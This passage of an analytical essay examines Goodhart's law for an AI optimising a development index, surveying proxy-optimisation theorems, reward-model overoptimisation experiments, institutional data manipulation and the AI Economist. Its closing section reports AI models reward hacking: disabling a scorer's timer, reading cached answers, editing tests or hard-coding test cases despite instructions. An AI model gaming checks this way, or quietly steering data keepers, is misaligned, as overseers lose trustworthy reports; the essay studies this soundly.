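3. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable.
4. The robot moves towards the highest score available, so it ends up somewhere unacceptable.

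Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. If each further unit of resources spent on income adds less to people's lives, and the addition shrinks towards zero, then trading more free time for income must eventually make people worse off. If people valued extra dollars and free hours at constant rates, the trade might never make them worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever compactness fails, the robot can push at least one incomplete proxy as high as it will go while people's lives keep returning to an acceptable level.

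The theorem also fails if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, because it can then raise the proxy only through real improvements. But someone has to tell the robot which attributes those are, and the designers couldn't write that list.

Another solution is to change the proxy as the world changes. At each step, the designers include in the proxy whatever people would currently gain most from, relative to the resources it uses. As long as the robot doesn't waste resources, small increases in that proxy make people better off. If the designers also choose the attributes people would gain most and least from by this measure, and hold all the others fixed at each step, the process leads to the best possible state. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from revising its goal. If the robot might waste resources,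 the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

The model also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, which is only partly true of what the IHDI omits. Treating malaria both lengthens lives and spares people months of fever, so a system could not save money by giving up only the second benefit. Rest does compete with income, but people who never rest die younger and produce less, so the IHDI would start to fall before rest reached its floor. Political freedom is less protected, because a government can abolish elections and still keep its people healthy, schooled and productive. The theorem therefore gives the most reason to worry about things that the IHDI neither counts nor depends on.

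UNDP's ceilings weaken the result a little, because the proof requires a proxy that rises with every increase in a counted attribute. If health, schooling and income in the table each had a ceiling of 25, the system would gain nothing by cutting free time below 25 units. But under the IHDI's ceilings, a system could still raise the score by increasing equality.

### When the index is nearly right

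In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine what could still go wrong if designers tried to avoid these problems by counting everything. In their model, researchers train an AI until its values pass a test of closeness to human values, then deploy it with more and more optimising power. They call the AI's values catastrophic if, in the limit, those values lead to the worst outcome people can get, regardless of the starting point or the optimisation method. In a partial catastrophe, people end up at or below some chosen level.

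The first test limits how many states the AI may misjudge. In the example, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, zero. An AI that agrees about the first three but rates the collision at 1 makes only one mistake, but will choose to cause the collision. Unless people rate some state as perfect, a single mistake can always be enough to make the AI choose the worst state.

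The result is less bleak if people are easier to please. Suppose there are 1,000 states and people consider 200 of them perfect. For the AI's values to guarantee catastrophe, they would have to rank a terrible state too high and all 200 perfect states too low, since otherwise the AI might choose a perfect one. That requires errors on at least 201 states, so a test that allowed errors on no more than 20 per cent of states would rule out guaranteed catastrophe.

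In a second version, the states form a continuum, and the AI's values may differ from people's by more than a small tolerance on only a small fraction of the states. No test of this kind rules out catastrophe, however strict it is. The proof constructs AI values that match human values except for a spike of high value at the worst possible state. The spike is thin enough for the test to miss, but a strong optimiser will seek out that state. A guarantee that every policy's score is within some small error of its true value would rule out the spike.

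Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. They call their own spiked example unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be fine. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values, and their model doesn't provide those probabilities.

The third version is the closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The AI now cares about every attribute that people care about, but trades them off at different rates than people would. Cross and colleagues consider the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which increasing one attribute means reducing another. A partly catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some state on that frontier is bad enough for people. For example, a restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction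 could give the number of meals so much weight that it serves as many as possible and satisfies nobody.

Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, every proxy that omits something does badly if the floor is low enough. Here, proxies that omit nothing can do well or badly, and a moderate mistake about weights causes a moderate loss. In the country with 100 units of effort, suppose the index gives free time 5 per cent of the weight, when people would give it 25 per cent. Full optimisation then leaves 5 units of free time, and people end up at 20.0 out of a possible 25. With a weight of 1 per cent they end up at 13.8, and with no weight they end up at zero.

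That isn't true of every mistake about weights. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that passes through an intermediate state, useful only as a means, to reach a final goal. It gets a large reward at the goal, then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each visit takes about 100 steps, so pursuing it earns about 1 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5 per step, the system does better by staying there forever and never reaching the goal. Income is largely a means, as Sen argued, but the IHDI counts it as an end. The index also counts longer lives, which limits the damage, but a system judged on yearly averages could still choose steady income over a slow investment in something people want the income for.

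How much would designers have to specify to be safe? Marklund and colleagues, whose model predicts catastrophe from very capable systems with fixed objectives, derive a minimum number of bits:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the value an outcome must have to count as safe, and $w$ is close to the value that results from optimising an arbitrary goal. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This chance matters because any one safe outcome that designers describe probably can't be reached, so they have to describe many more.

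The answer varies enormously with these numbers. If $v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, roughly the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues give a much larger example, an AI that maintains a company's software. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of descriptions. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help in judging another, so learning that one famine was bad wouldn't help the system judge the next. They allow for similar outcomes in an extended version and still expect the requirement to be far too large to meet, though that depends on how many kinds of outcome the system could encounter.

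### When errors are sometimes enormous

None of these models has any randomness in the proxy's errors. A different group of results starts from the simplest possible picture, in which the measured score $M$ is the true value $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1. A plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because true value and error contribute equally, on average, to a high score. A plan that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in true value, so stronger optimisation always raises the expected true value.

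Now suppose real improvements still follow a bell curve, but the score is exactly right for 999 plans in every 1,000. The remaining plan corrupts the survey, which adds 10 to its score. The table shows what happens as a system becomes more selective.

| Share of plans kept | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 3.4 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 0 |
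| Top 0.01% | 11.8 | 1.75 |

When the system keeps the top 0.1 per cent of plans, almost all of them are corrupting, and on average they are no better than a plan picked at random. The true value recovers in the last row because all the corrupting plans have the same error, so the system is choosing the best of them. If errors varied in size, with larger ones always a little rarer, stricter selection would keep finding plans with larger errors, and the true value might never recover.

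Statisticians call an error like that *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls, as with the sizes of earthquakes or fortunes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens for several combinations, still assuming that the error doesn't depend on the true value. They call the effect weak if further optimisation stops helping and strong if it does harm.

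| True value | Error | Effect of stricter selection on the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | Rises, then falls back to the level of an unselected plan |
| Power law | Power law | Keeps rising if the true value has the heavier tail; can fall if the error has |

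The fall in the third row has a simple cause. Suppose the system accepts plans that score at least $m$. Among accepted plans with true value $g$, the average score is

$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a lighter tail. With $m$ at 5 and $\beta$ at 4, worthless plans that get through score 7.5 on average, while the best possible plans, with a true value of 1, score 7. A worthless plan needed a larger error to get through, and with a power law the errors that clear a higher bar also overshoot it by more. So among the accepted plans, the higher scores belong to the worse ones.

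El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are alarming for a social index, but they don't apply in every case. In one example where the true value was also heavy-tailed, the rule would put the limit near the top 1 in 256, but a strong effect appeared only around the top 1 in 4 million.

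El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the system underestimated this shift, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539. This is a toy example, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say it isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that choosing the version with the best measured score can give a very poor result even when the measure correlates well with the true goal.

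### When errors depend on how good a plan is

In practice the error is unlikely to be independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For bell curves, let $a$ be the variance of the true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, which is positive if better plans tend to have larger errors. When a system accepts only plans with scores above a high threshold $m$, their expected true value is about

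$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c} \times m$$

With $a$ and $b$ both 1 and $c$ zero, this gives the earlier answer of half the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees that $a + c$ is positive. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. Since $a + c$ is the covariance between the score and the true value, a negative fraction means that the two were negatively correlated before any optimisation. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves, a proxy that is good to start with stays useful however strongly the system optimises it.

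They call this case *benign*. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted plans keeps going up, even though the correlation between score and true value among those plans falls towards zero. The score therefore helps less and less to tell the accepted plans apart. Someone who looked only at the best-scoring plans would conclude that the measure had stopped working, but it would be a mistake to stop using it.

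Their heavy-tailed example gives the opposite result. In it, the error is largest, on average, for the plans that do people least good. As the threshold rises, the true value falls to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. Oddly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter, because in this example a very large error is then stronger evidence of a very bad plan. A national index could have errors like this if the worst-governed districts also kept the worst records.

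Light tails don't guarantee safety if the error depends on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which the score is right on average for every plan. The true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad plans, but for mediocre ones (between −1 and 1) it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The average true value is about 0.74 among plans that score at least 1, but about 0.34 among plans that score at least 3, because most of those are mediocre plans with lucky errors. The paper gives zero as the limit of this average as the minimum score rises. The limit should be 1, because the best mediocre plans need the least luck to score highly, but it is still true that the average true value doesn't keep rising with the score.

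### Why a penalty for unusual behaviour may not help

Chatbot developers hope that their penalty for straying from the original model will keep such errors under control. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $Q$ gives the probabilities of the original model's actions and $P$ those of the new one's, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

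Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping a new model close to the original can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. The new model can behave exactly like the original almost all the time and very occasionally do something that the proxy hugely overrates. The larger the error, the less often the model has to exploit it to raise its average score.

Suppose the goal is to raise a model's average score by 10 points. The table compares a heavy-tailed error, where the original model's chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$, with a light-tailed one, where the chance is $e^{-t}$.

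| Size of the error | How often the model uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the model gets its 10 points for almost no penalty, and people get no benefit. With light-tailed errors, the huge errors were so improbable under the original model that using them still incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty lets the true value grow without limit, provided nothing else bounds it.

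Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models to see which case applied. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly like a bell curve, and so did one model's scores for 30,000 random strings. The other model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for a text that a reward model overrated. A policy that produced the best such text 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that the reward models of the time were not open to the trick, though a better search might have found larger errors. Kwa and colleagues add that training wouldn't necessarily find a policy that uses the trick, even where one exists.

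### Measurements on reward models

If reward models have light tails, the theorems for independent errors predict that optimising harder should keep helping. In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it eventually stopped helping. They couldn't collect enough human judgements to trace a whole curve, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

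The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curve for reinforcement learning was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the model is worse than before training. The two coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the curve for one size from the others. Adding a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

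Kwa and colleagues think the fall most likely happens because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. Texts that a proxy scores far too highly may have features that people dislike.

Later work partly supports this pattern. Some developers now train chatbots directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score, and that it fits about twice as well as a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers shifted the curve but didn't remove the problem, and may have made it worse.

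The newest measurements are from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies, built on the Qwen3 models, have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions and had the gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs. They wanted to know how far a given amount of data allows a system to go. In their theory, with $K$ for the permitted KL divergence and $M$ now for the number of comparisons, the largest possible gain is roughly

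$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of answers and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a typical question. A law of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments, with different proxy sizes, with noisy comparisons and with two methods of optimisation.

The first part of the 2022 curve, where the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, therefore appears again with newer models. After that, the 2022 curve turns down, while the 2026 curve levels off once $K$ reaches $\ln(pM)$. Aouad and colleagues still warn that a system allowed to go further risks over-optimising, but they also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, a system can keep a fixed fraction of the best possible gain however large $K$ is. In that construction, the original model chooses only among answers that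 the comparisons cover, so the system never produces an answer whose proxy score is an extrapolation. Whether the gain eventually declines therefore depends on the proxy.

More data raises the limit only slowly. If every answer is relevant to every question, ten times as many comparisons raise it by less than 10 per cent. All of these experiments tested written answers judged by a second model. None tested a system that can change the world it is scored on, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider that ability a likely source of heavy tails.

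### Why should the gap be harmful?

A proxy that differs from the true goal will nearly always do less good than the goal itself would. It doesn't follow that it will do harm. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, made this point in *The reverse Goodhart problem* (2021). Take a proxy $U$ and a true goal $V$, and suppose that maximising $U$ eventually makes $V$ fall. Now define a second goal:

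$$V' = 2U - V$$

In every situation, $V'$ is as far from $U$ as $V$ is, but on the other side. If $U$ goes from 10 to 20 while $V$ goes from 10 to 5, $V'$ goes from 10 to 35. Someone with the goal $V'$ would get far more from increasing the proxy than they had hoped for. So the size of the gap between a proxy and a goal can't explain why increasing the proxy should do harm. Anyone who expects harm needs a reason to think that human values are like $V$ rather than $V'$.

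There is good reason to expect stronger optimisation to do harm when the proxy omits attributes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people want more of every attribute, and the robot takes from the ones the proxy omits. In the country with 100 units of effort, people with the mirror-image goal $V'$ would be glad to lose their free time. Few people would be glad to lose free time, safety or political freedom.

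Some of the benefits the IHDI omits do behave as Armstrong's mirror image suggests, though. A woman who learns to read can check a contract, write to her son abroad and follow an election, but the index counts only her years at school. These benefits come with the schooling, so a system that taught more women to read would do more good than its score showed. They would disappear if the system found an easier way to add years of schooling without teaching women to read.

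The results on trade-offs also partly support Carlsmith's doubt that every small difference in values is fatal. Other people mostly care about the same things in different proportions, and in the country with 100 units of effort, people still got 20.0 out of 25 when the index gave free time a fifth of its proper weight. Cross and colleagues showed that whether people would do as well in a real case depends on the worst state on the Pareto frontier. The case for expecting harm is much stronger in Yudkowsky's examples, such as a goal that leaves out consciousness, because they give something no weight at all. The IHDI contains both kinds of mistake, since the value it places on a year of life may be wrong by a factor of two or three, which people might well survive, and it gives no weight to political freedom.

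### What the IHDI's errors look like

Placing the IHDI among these cases requires knowing how low the things it omits can fall before the index drops too. Researchers could study some of this today, for instance by looking at how much illness or overwork a country can have before its life expectancy or income falls. It is already fairly clear that political freedom can be very low while the index stays high, since several countries with very little of it have an HDI above 0.800.

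The answer also depends on how large the errors can get. The IHDI can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe, in which a model earns an unlimited score from errors it rarely exploits. But a bounded score can still be very wrong about a plan whose true value is terrible, such as the massacre that raises the index ten years later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in such cases the tail of the goal's own distribution is what matters, so the danger depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how often they go with a good score. If only one plan in a billion is like this, the danger is much smaller for a system that considers a thousand plans than for one that considers them all.

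Finally, one would need to know whether the errors are larger for bad plans than for good ones. The useful test is to take only the places where the index has risen most and check whether pupils there can read and adults say their lives have improved. If those places are doing better than the rest, the index is still useful at that level of optimisation, even if it can no longer rank them against each other. A correlation across all countries between the IHDI and an independent measure of people's lives wouldn't settle the question. Nepal's 753 local governments would give seven or eight places in the top 1 per cent, too few to estimate how heavy a tail is. Their records would also cover only policies that at least one of them had already tried.

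## What do institutions and AI systems do when they are scored?

No country has let an AI run its development policy, so nobody has seen what a system would do with the IHDI as its goal. But officials have worked under targets and rankings for decades, and investigators have sometimes found out how they improved their numbers. More recently, researchers have let a learned planner set taxes in a simulated economy and have measured how often AI systems cheat on programming tests.

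### The Doing Business ranking

For 17 editions, the World Bank ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. Local lawyers and accountants described the rules an imaginary company would face, such as how many days it would need to register, and the Bank combined the results into one score per country. *Doing Business*, a review by outside economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), reports that the ranking featured in national election campaigns and that the Bank cited it as a basis for $15.5 billion of lending.

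In October 2017, just before the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* report went to print, China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th. The Bank was asking its members for more capital and expected China to play a key role. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers the Bank hired to investigate, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. They describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

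1. Aides to the Bank's president had staff calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included. This would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive ruled it out for political reasons.
2. Staff considered scoring China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two. They dropped this because it would have raised other countries as well.
3. A small group then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without disturbing the rest of the report. They changed three, which added nearly one point to China's score and put it back at 78th.

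The first idea was to reinterpret "China", and the second was to change the method. Staff altered data only when neither worked. One of the three changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. This was easy to defend because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and it did not affect other countries' scores because none of them had a similar law.

Machen and colleagues concluded that the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, played a key role in the changes. They found no proof that the president, Jim Yong Kim, had ordered them, and did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. Georgieva has strongly denied the findings, according to South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’*.

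Two years later, a senior official wanted Jordan removed from the top of the list of most improved countries. He sent an employee to check Jordan's data, which turned out to be correct, so staff raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. The official also had staff leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan. With the corrected data, Azerbaijan would have been among the ten most improved countries (Taipei Times, 2020). An internal audit found that nine of the 15 people on the team had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them had done so.

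Staff reported the problems in June 2020, after that official had left. The Bank paused the report, and World Bank (2020) announced corrections for the four countries affected. In September 2021 the Bank ended the ranking. World Bank (2021) cites the findings of its reviews and audits, and says the allegations had raised ethical questions about staff and former board officials.

The Bank had spent years fixing this index. It stopped rewarding countries for having the lowest taxes, dropped a measure that penalised job protection, and revised the tax indicator nine times. These changes addressed complaints about what the index rewarded, but they did not stop people with access to the data from altering them. Alfaro and colleagues advised the Bank to keep collecting the data but stop combining them into an overall score and ranking, which they thought invited interference.

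They also report that Bank staff named several countries where they believed government officials had told the local experts how to answer. On some topics the Bank relied on only one or two experts per country. Meanwhile, the Bank was selling governments advice on how to improve their scores.

Even honest improvements in the score may not have done much good. The Bank cited published research to support nine of its indicators, but only one of those papers tested whether the intended outcome changed when a country's score changed. The others mostly showed that countries with better scores also did better in other ways. Such a correlation doesn't show that raising the score improves the outcome, which is the problem in causal Goodhart.

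An AI would not have the Bank's political worries, but the case shows a weakness in the obvious safeguard of preventing the scored party from editing the data. None of the ranked countries could edit the data tables. Bank staff made every change, because their managers wanted a particular result. An AI with no access to Nepal's survey records could still get them changed if it could influence the people who keep them. It could also choose changes that an inspector would accept when checking them one at a time.

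### Misreporting the HDI's own inputs

UNDP gets its income data from international agencies, which depend heavily on what governments report. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) tested those reports against satellite images of night-time lights, which increase with economic activity and which governments can't easily fake.

The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. It models reported growth as $\beta\ell$ in democracies and $(\beta+\gamma)\ell$ in autocracies, where $\ell$ is the growth in a country's lights. If lights track the real economy equally well in both, autocracies exaggerate their growth by $\gamma/\beta$ relative to democracies. Martinez estimates this exaggeration at about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent a year becomes 2.7 per cent in the official figures.

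Martinez found that the gap remained after allowing for many differences, such as in industry, that might make lights track the economy differently in autocracies. The gap also grew when governments had more reason to exaggerate, which a difference in industries would not explain. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, an earlier draft (Martinez, 2017), lists three such times: years of low growth, the run-up to elections, and the period after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid.

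Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, also used night lights and estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. This agrees with Martinez's estimate for countries with true growth of roughly 1.4 to 4.3 per cent a year. However, Martinez's comparison can only measure how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, so it would miss any exaggeration common to both.

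Because the IHDI uses the logarithm of income, this kind of misreporting has a limited effect on the index. If a country reported annual growth of 2.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent for 20 years, its official income would be about 15 per cent too high. With Nepal's other figures unchanged, that would raise its IHDI from 0.437 to 0.442, slightly less than the gain from two more years of life expectancy. A system could raise the index faster by falsifying schooling data.

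There is also evidence that schools misreport enrolment. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015), Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman compared official statistics from several African countries with independent household surveys. When governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment rates rose above the rates the surveys found. The grant gave schools a reason to report extra pupils, and the false figures misled their own governments. Sandefur and Glassman also found that governments misreported to donors in an aid programme that paid for reported vaccinations.

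Expected years of schooling is calculated from enrolment, so a system with the goal of raising the IHDI could inflate the figure without altering any records itself, by paying schools per pupil and accepting whatever enrolment they reported. A designer might call this negligence rather than tampering, but it would still raise the score.

The punishment for reporting bad news has sometimes been much worse than a lost grant. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it did not like the results. Death rates and income per person both depend on population counts, so a false census can distort two parts of the HDI.

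The studies of night lights suggest that designers could check an AI's results against a measure the system gains nothing by changing. Lights could expose exaggerated growth figures because no government's reputation depended on how bright its country looked from space. Like the satellite estimates, lights would stop being reliable if designers made them part of the AI's objective.

### A hospital target that did both harm and good

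In the 2000s, the English government told hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's study of the results. According to the official figures, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients in time, but when researchers surveyed the patients, only 69 per cent said they had been seen in time.

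Some hospitals cancelled planned operations to move staff to the emergency department, some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, and others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. The cancelled operations are an example of what Bevan and Hood call output distortion, in which managers meet a target by letting something unmeasured get worse. They took the term from studies of Soviet factories, which also describe managers who exceeded their plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, because a large success would have raised the next year's target. An AI whose IHDI target was set each year from the previous year's result would have the same reason to hold back improvements.

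Even so, patients seem to have benefited from the target. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye compared the spike in patients leaving the emergency department just before the four-hour limit with the pattern they would have expected without a target. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital, at considerable cost. But deaths fell by 14 per cent, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits were the reason.

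The two findings are compatible. Hospitals gamed the target in some cases and treated people faster in others, and the benefits of faster treatment outweighed the distortions. The measured quantity was also close to the true goal, because waiting can kill an emergency patient. Life expectancy is similarly close to the goal it stands for, unlike years of enrolment. Doctors also had professional reasons to treat their patients well regardless of the target, which an AI that cared only about the index would lack.

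Thomas and Uminsky give another example, which is relevant to proposals to replace years of schooling with test results. Teachers and principals in several American states altered pupils' scores after the scores became the main way to judge teachers. This also harmed honest teachers. If one teacher inflates a class's scores, the pupils seem to get worse when an honest teacher takes over and their scores return to normal, and the honest teacher may lose their job. A system that compared Nepal's districts by test scores could close the most honest schools and copy the less honest ones.

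They propose using several measures together with people's own accounts, rather than reducing everything to one score. One of their examples is the Japanese company SoftBank, which measures performance over three time spans. Scoring a system over several time spans would fix a specific problem with the IHDI. A massacre of the poor might not show up in the index ten years later, but a system also scored on the index in every year before then would incur a huge penalty.

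### A planner that learned to set taxes

The experiment closest to giving an AI the IHDI as its goal is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce and Harvard built to design taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated world in which workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Some workers are more skilled and earn more for the same effort. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 days each.

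A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what people earn and trade, but not how skilled they are. Both the planner and the workers are neural networks that learn by trial and error. In the later version, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, each worker tries to maximise

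$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the worker's coins, $L$ is the labour done so far, and a larger $\eta$ makes extra coins lose their value faster.

The planner's goal in the main experiments is a composite index, productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This has the same structure as UNDP's income component, but not the same fault. Number the workers from 1, the poorest, to $N$, the richest, and write $x_i$ for worker $i$'s coins. The formula then simplifies to

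$$\text{productivity} \times \text{equality} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2(N-i)}{N-1}\,x_i$$

With four workers, an extra coin counts as 2 if it goes to the poorest, 1.33 if it goes to the second poorest, 0.67 if it goes to the second richest, and nothing if it goes to the richest. The planner therefore never gains by destroying anyone's coins, but under UNDP's formula, cutting a well-paid Nepali's income can raise the score.

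Training a planner and workers together is hard because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Workers who have not yet learned to earn anything may also give up if they face high taxes or get tired. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced the cost of labour, then taxes, and made early tax rates highly random so that the workers would learn to cope with many tax schedules.

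They compared the results with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rates for a simple economy where each person makes one decision. In that kind of economy, the learned planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the world of wood and stone, the 2020 version of the planner scored 16 per cent higher than the formula on the composite, with a higher top tax rate and larger subsidies for low earners. In one of the 2021 worlds, with four workers, the gain was 12 per cent on the composite and 8 per cent on a second measure, which averages the workers' welfare and gives more weight to those with low incomes.

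The workers learned to avoid tax, although nobody had programmed them to. They moved income from one tax year to another. Whether that pays depends on the schedule. Suppose the rate is 20 per cent on the first 100 coins, 50 per cent on the next 100, and 10 per cent on everything above that:

| Worker's earnings | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 coins each year | 70 | 70 | 140 |
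| 400 coins, then none | 90 | 0 | 90 |

A worker who saved up materials and sold all the houses in one year would keep 50 more coins for the same work. The learned planner beat the Saez formula despite this avoidance, because it had trained against workers who did it.

This is good evidence that an AI can optimise a composite index without wrecking the economy it manages, at least under these conditions. The planner could only change tax rates. It could not expel poor workers, redefine a coin or edit the score, and the simulation counted every coin correctly. A system running Nepal's development policy would have many more options, and most of the ways to game the IHDI depend on them. The composite also omits how hard people work, so a planner could raise it by getting everyone to work longer. The second measure does count labour, but this is possible only because the simulation records exactly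 how much each worker dislikes working.

The gains may also depend on the simulated workers. Zheng and colleagues tested one of their learned tax schedules on people recruited online and paid according to their results. With people, the schedule lost its 16 per cent advantage on the composite and did about as well as the Saez formula, though it still did better on the measure that favours low earners. People evidently respond to taxes differently from the simulated workers, and a planner trained on a simulation of Nepal would face the same problem on a much larger scale. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy.

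### How often AI systems exploit their scorer

Unlike the planner, AI systems that write and run code often have a way to cheat, and several groups have measured how often they use it.

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) on a set of difficult research tasks. On a larger set of general software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent). METR thought the most likely reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the part of the scorer that measured time.

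When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no every time, so ignorance does not explain the behavior. On one task, METR also told o3 in several different ways not to cheat, and it still cheated in most attempts. This is direct evidence that understanding UNDP's purpose would not be enough to make a system respect it.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating by altering the tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The researchers also told the models to stop and report a faulty test rather than work around it. In one version based on real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote programs that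 recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers.

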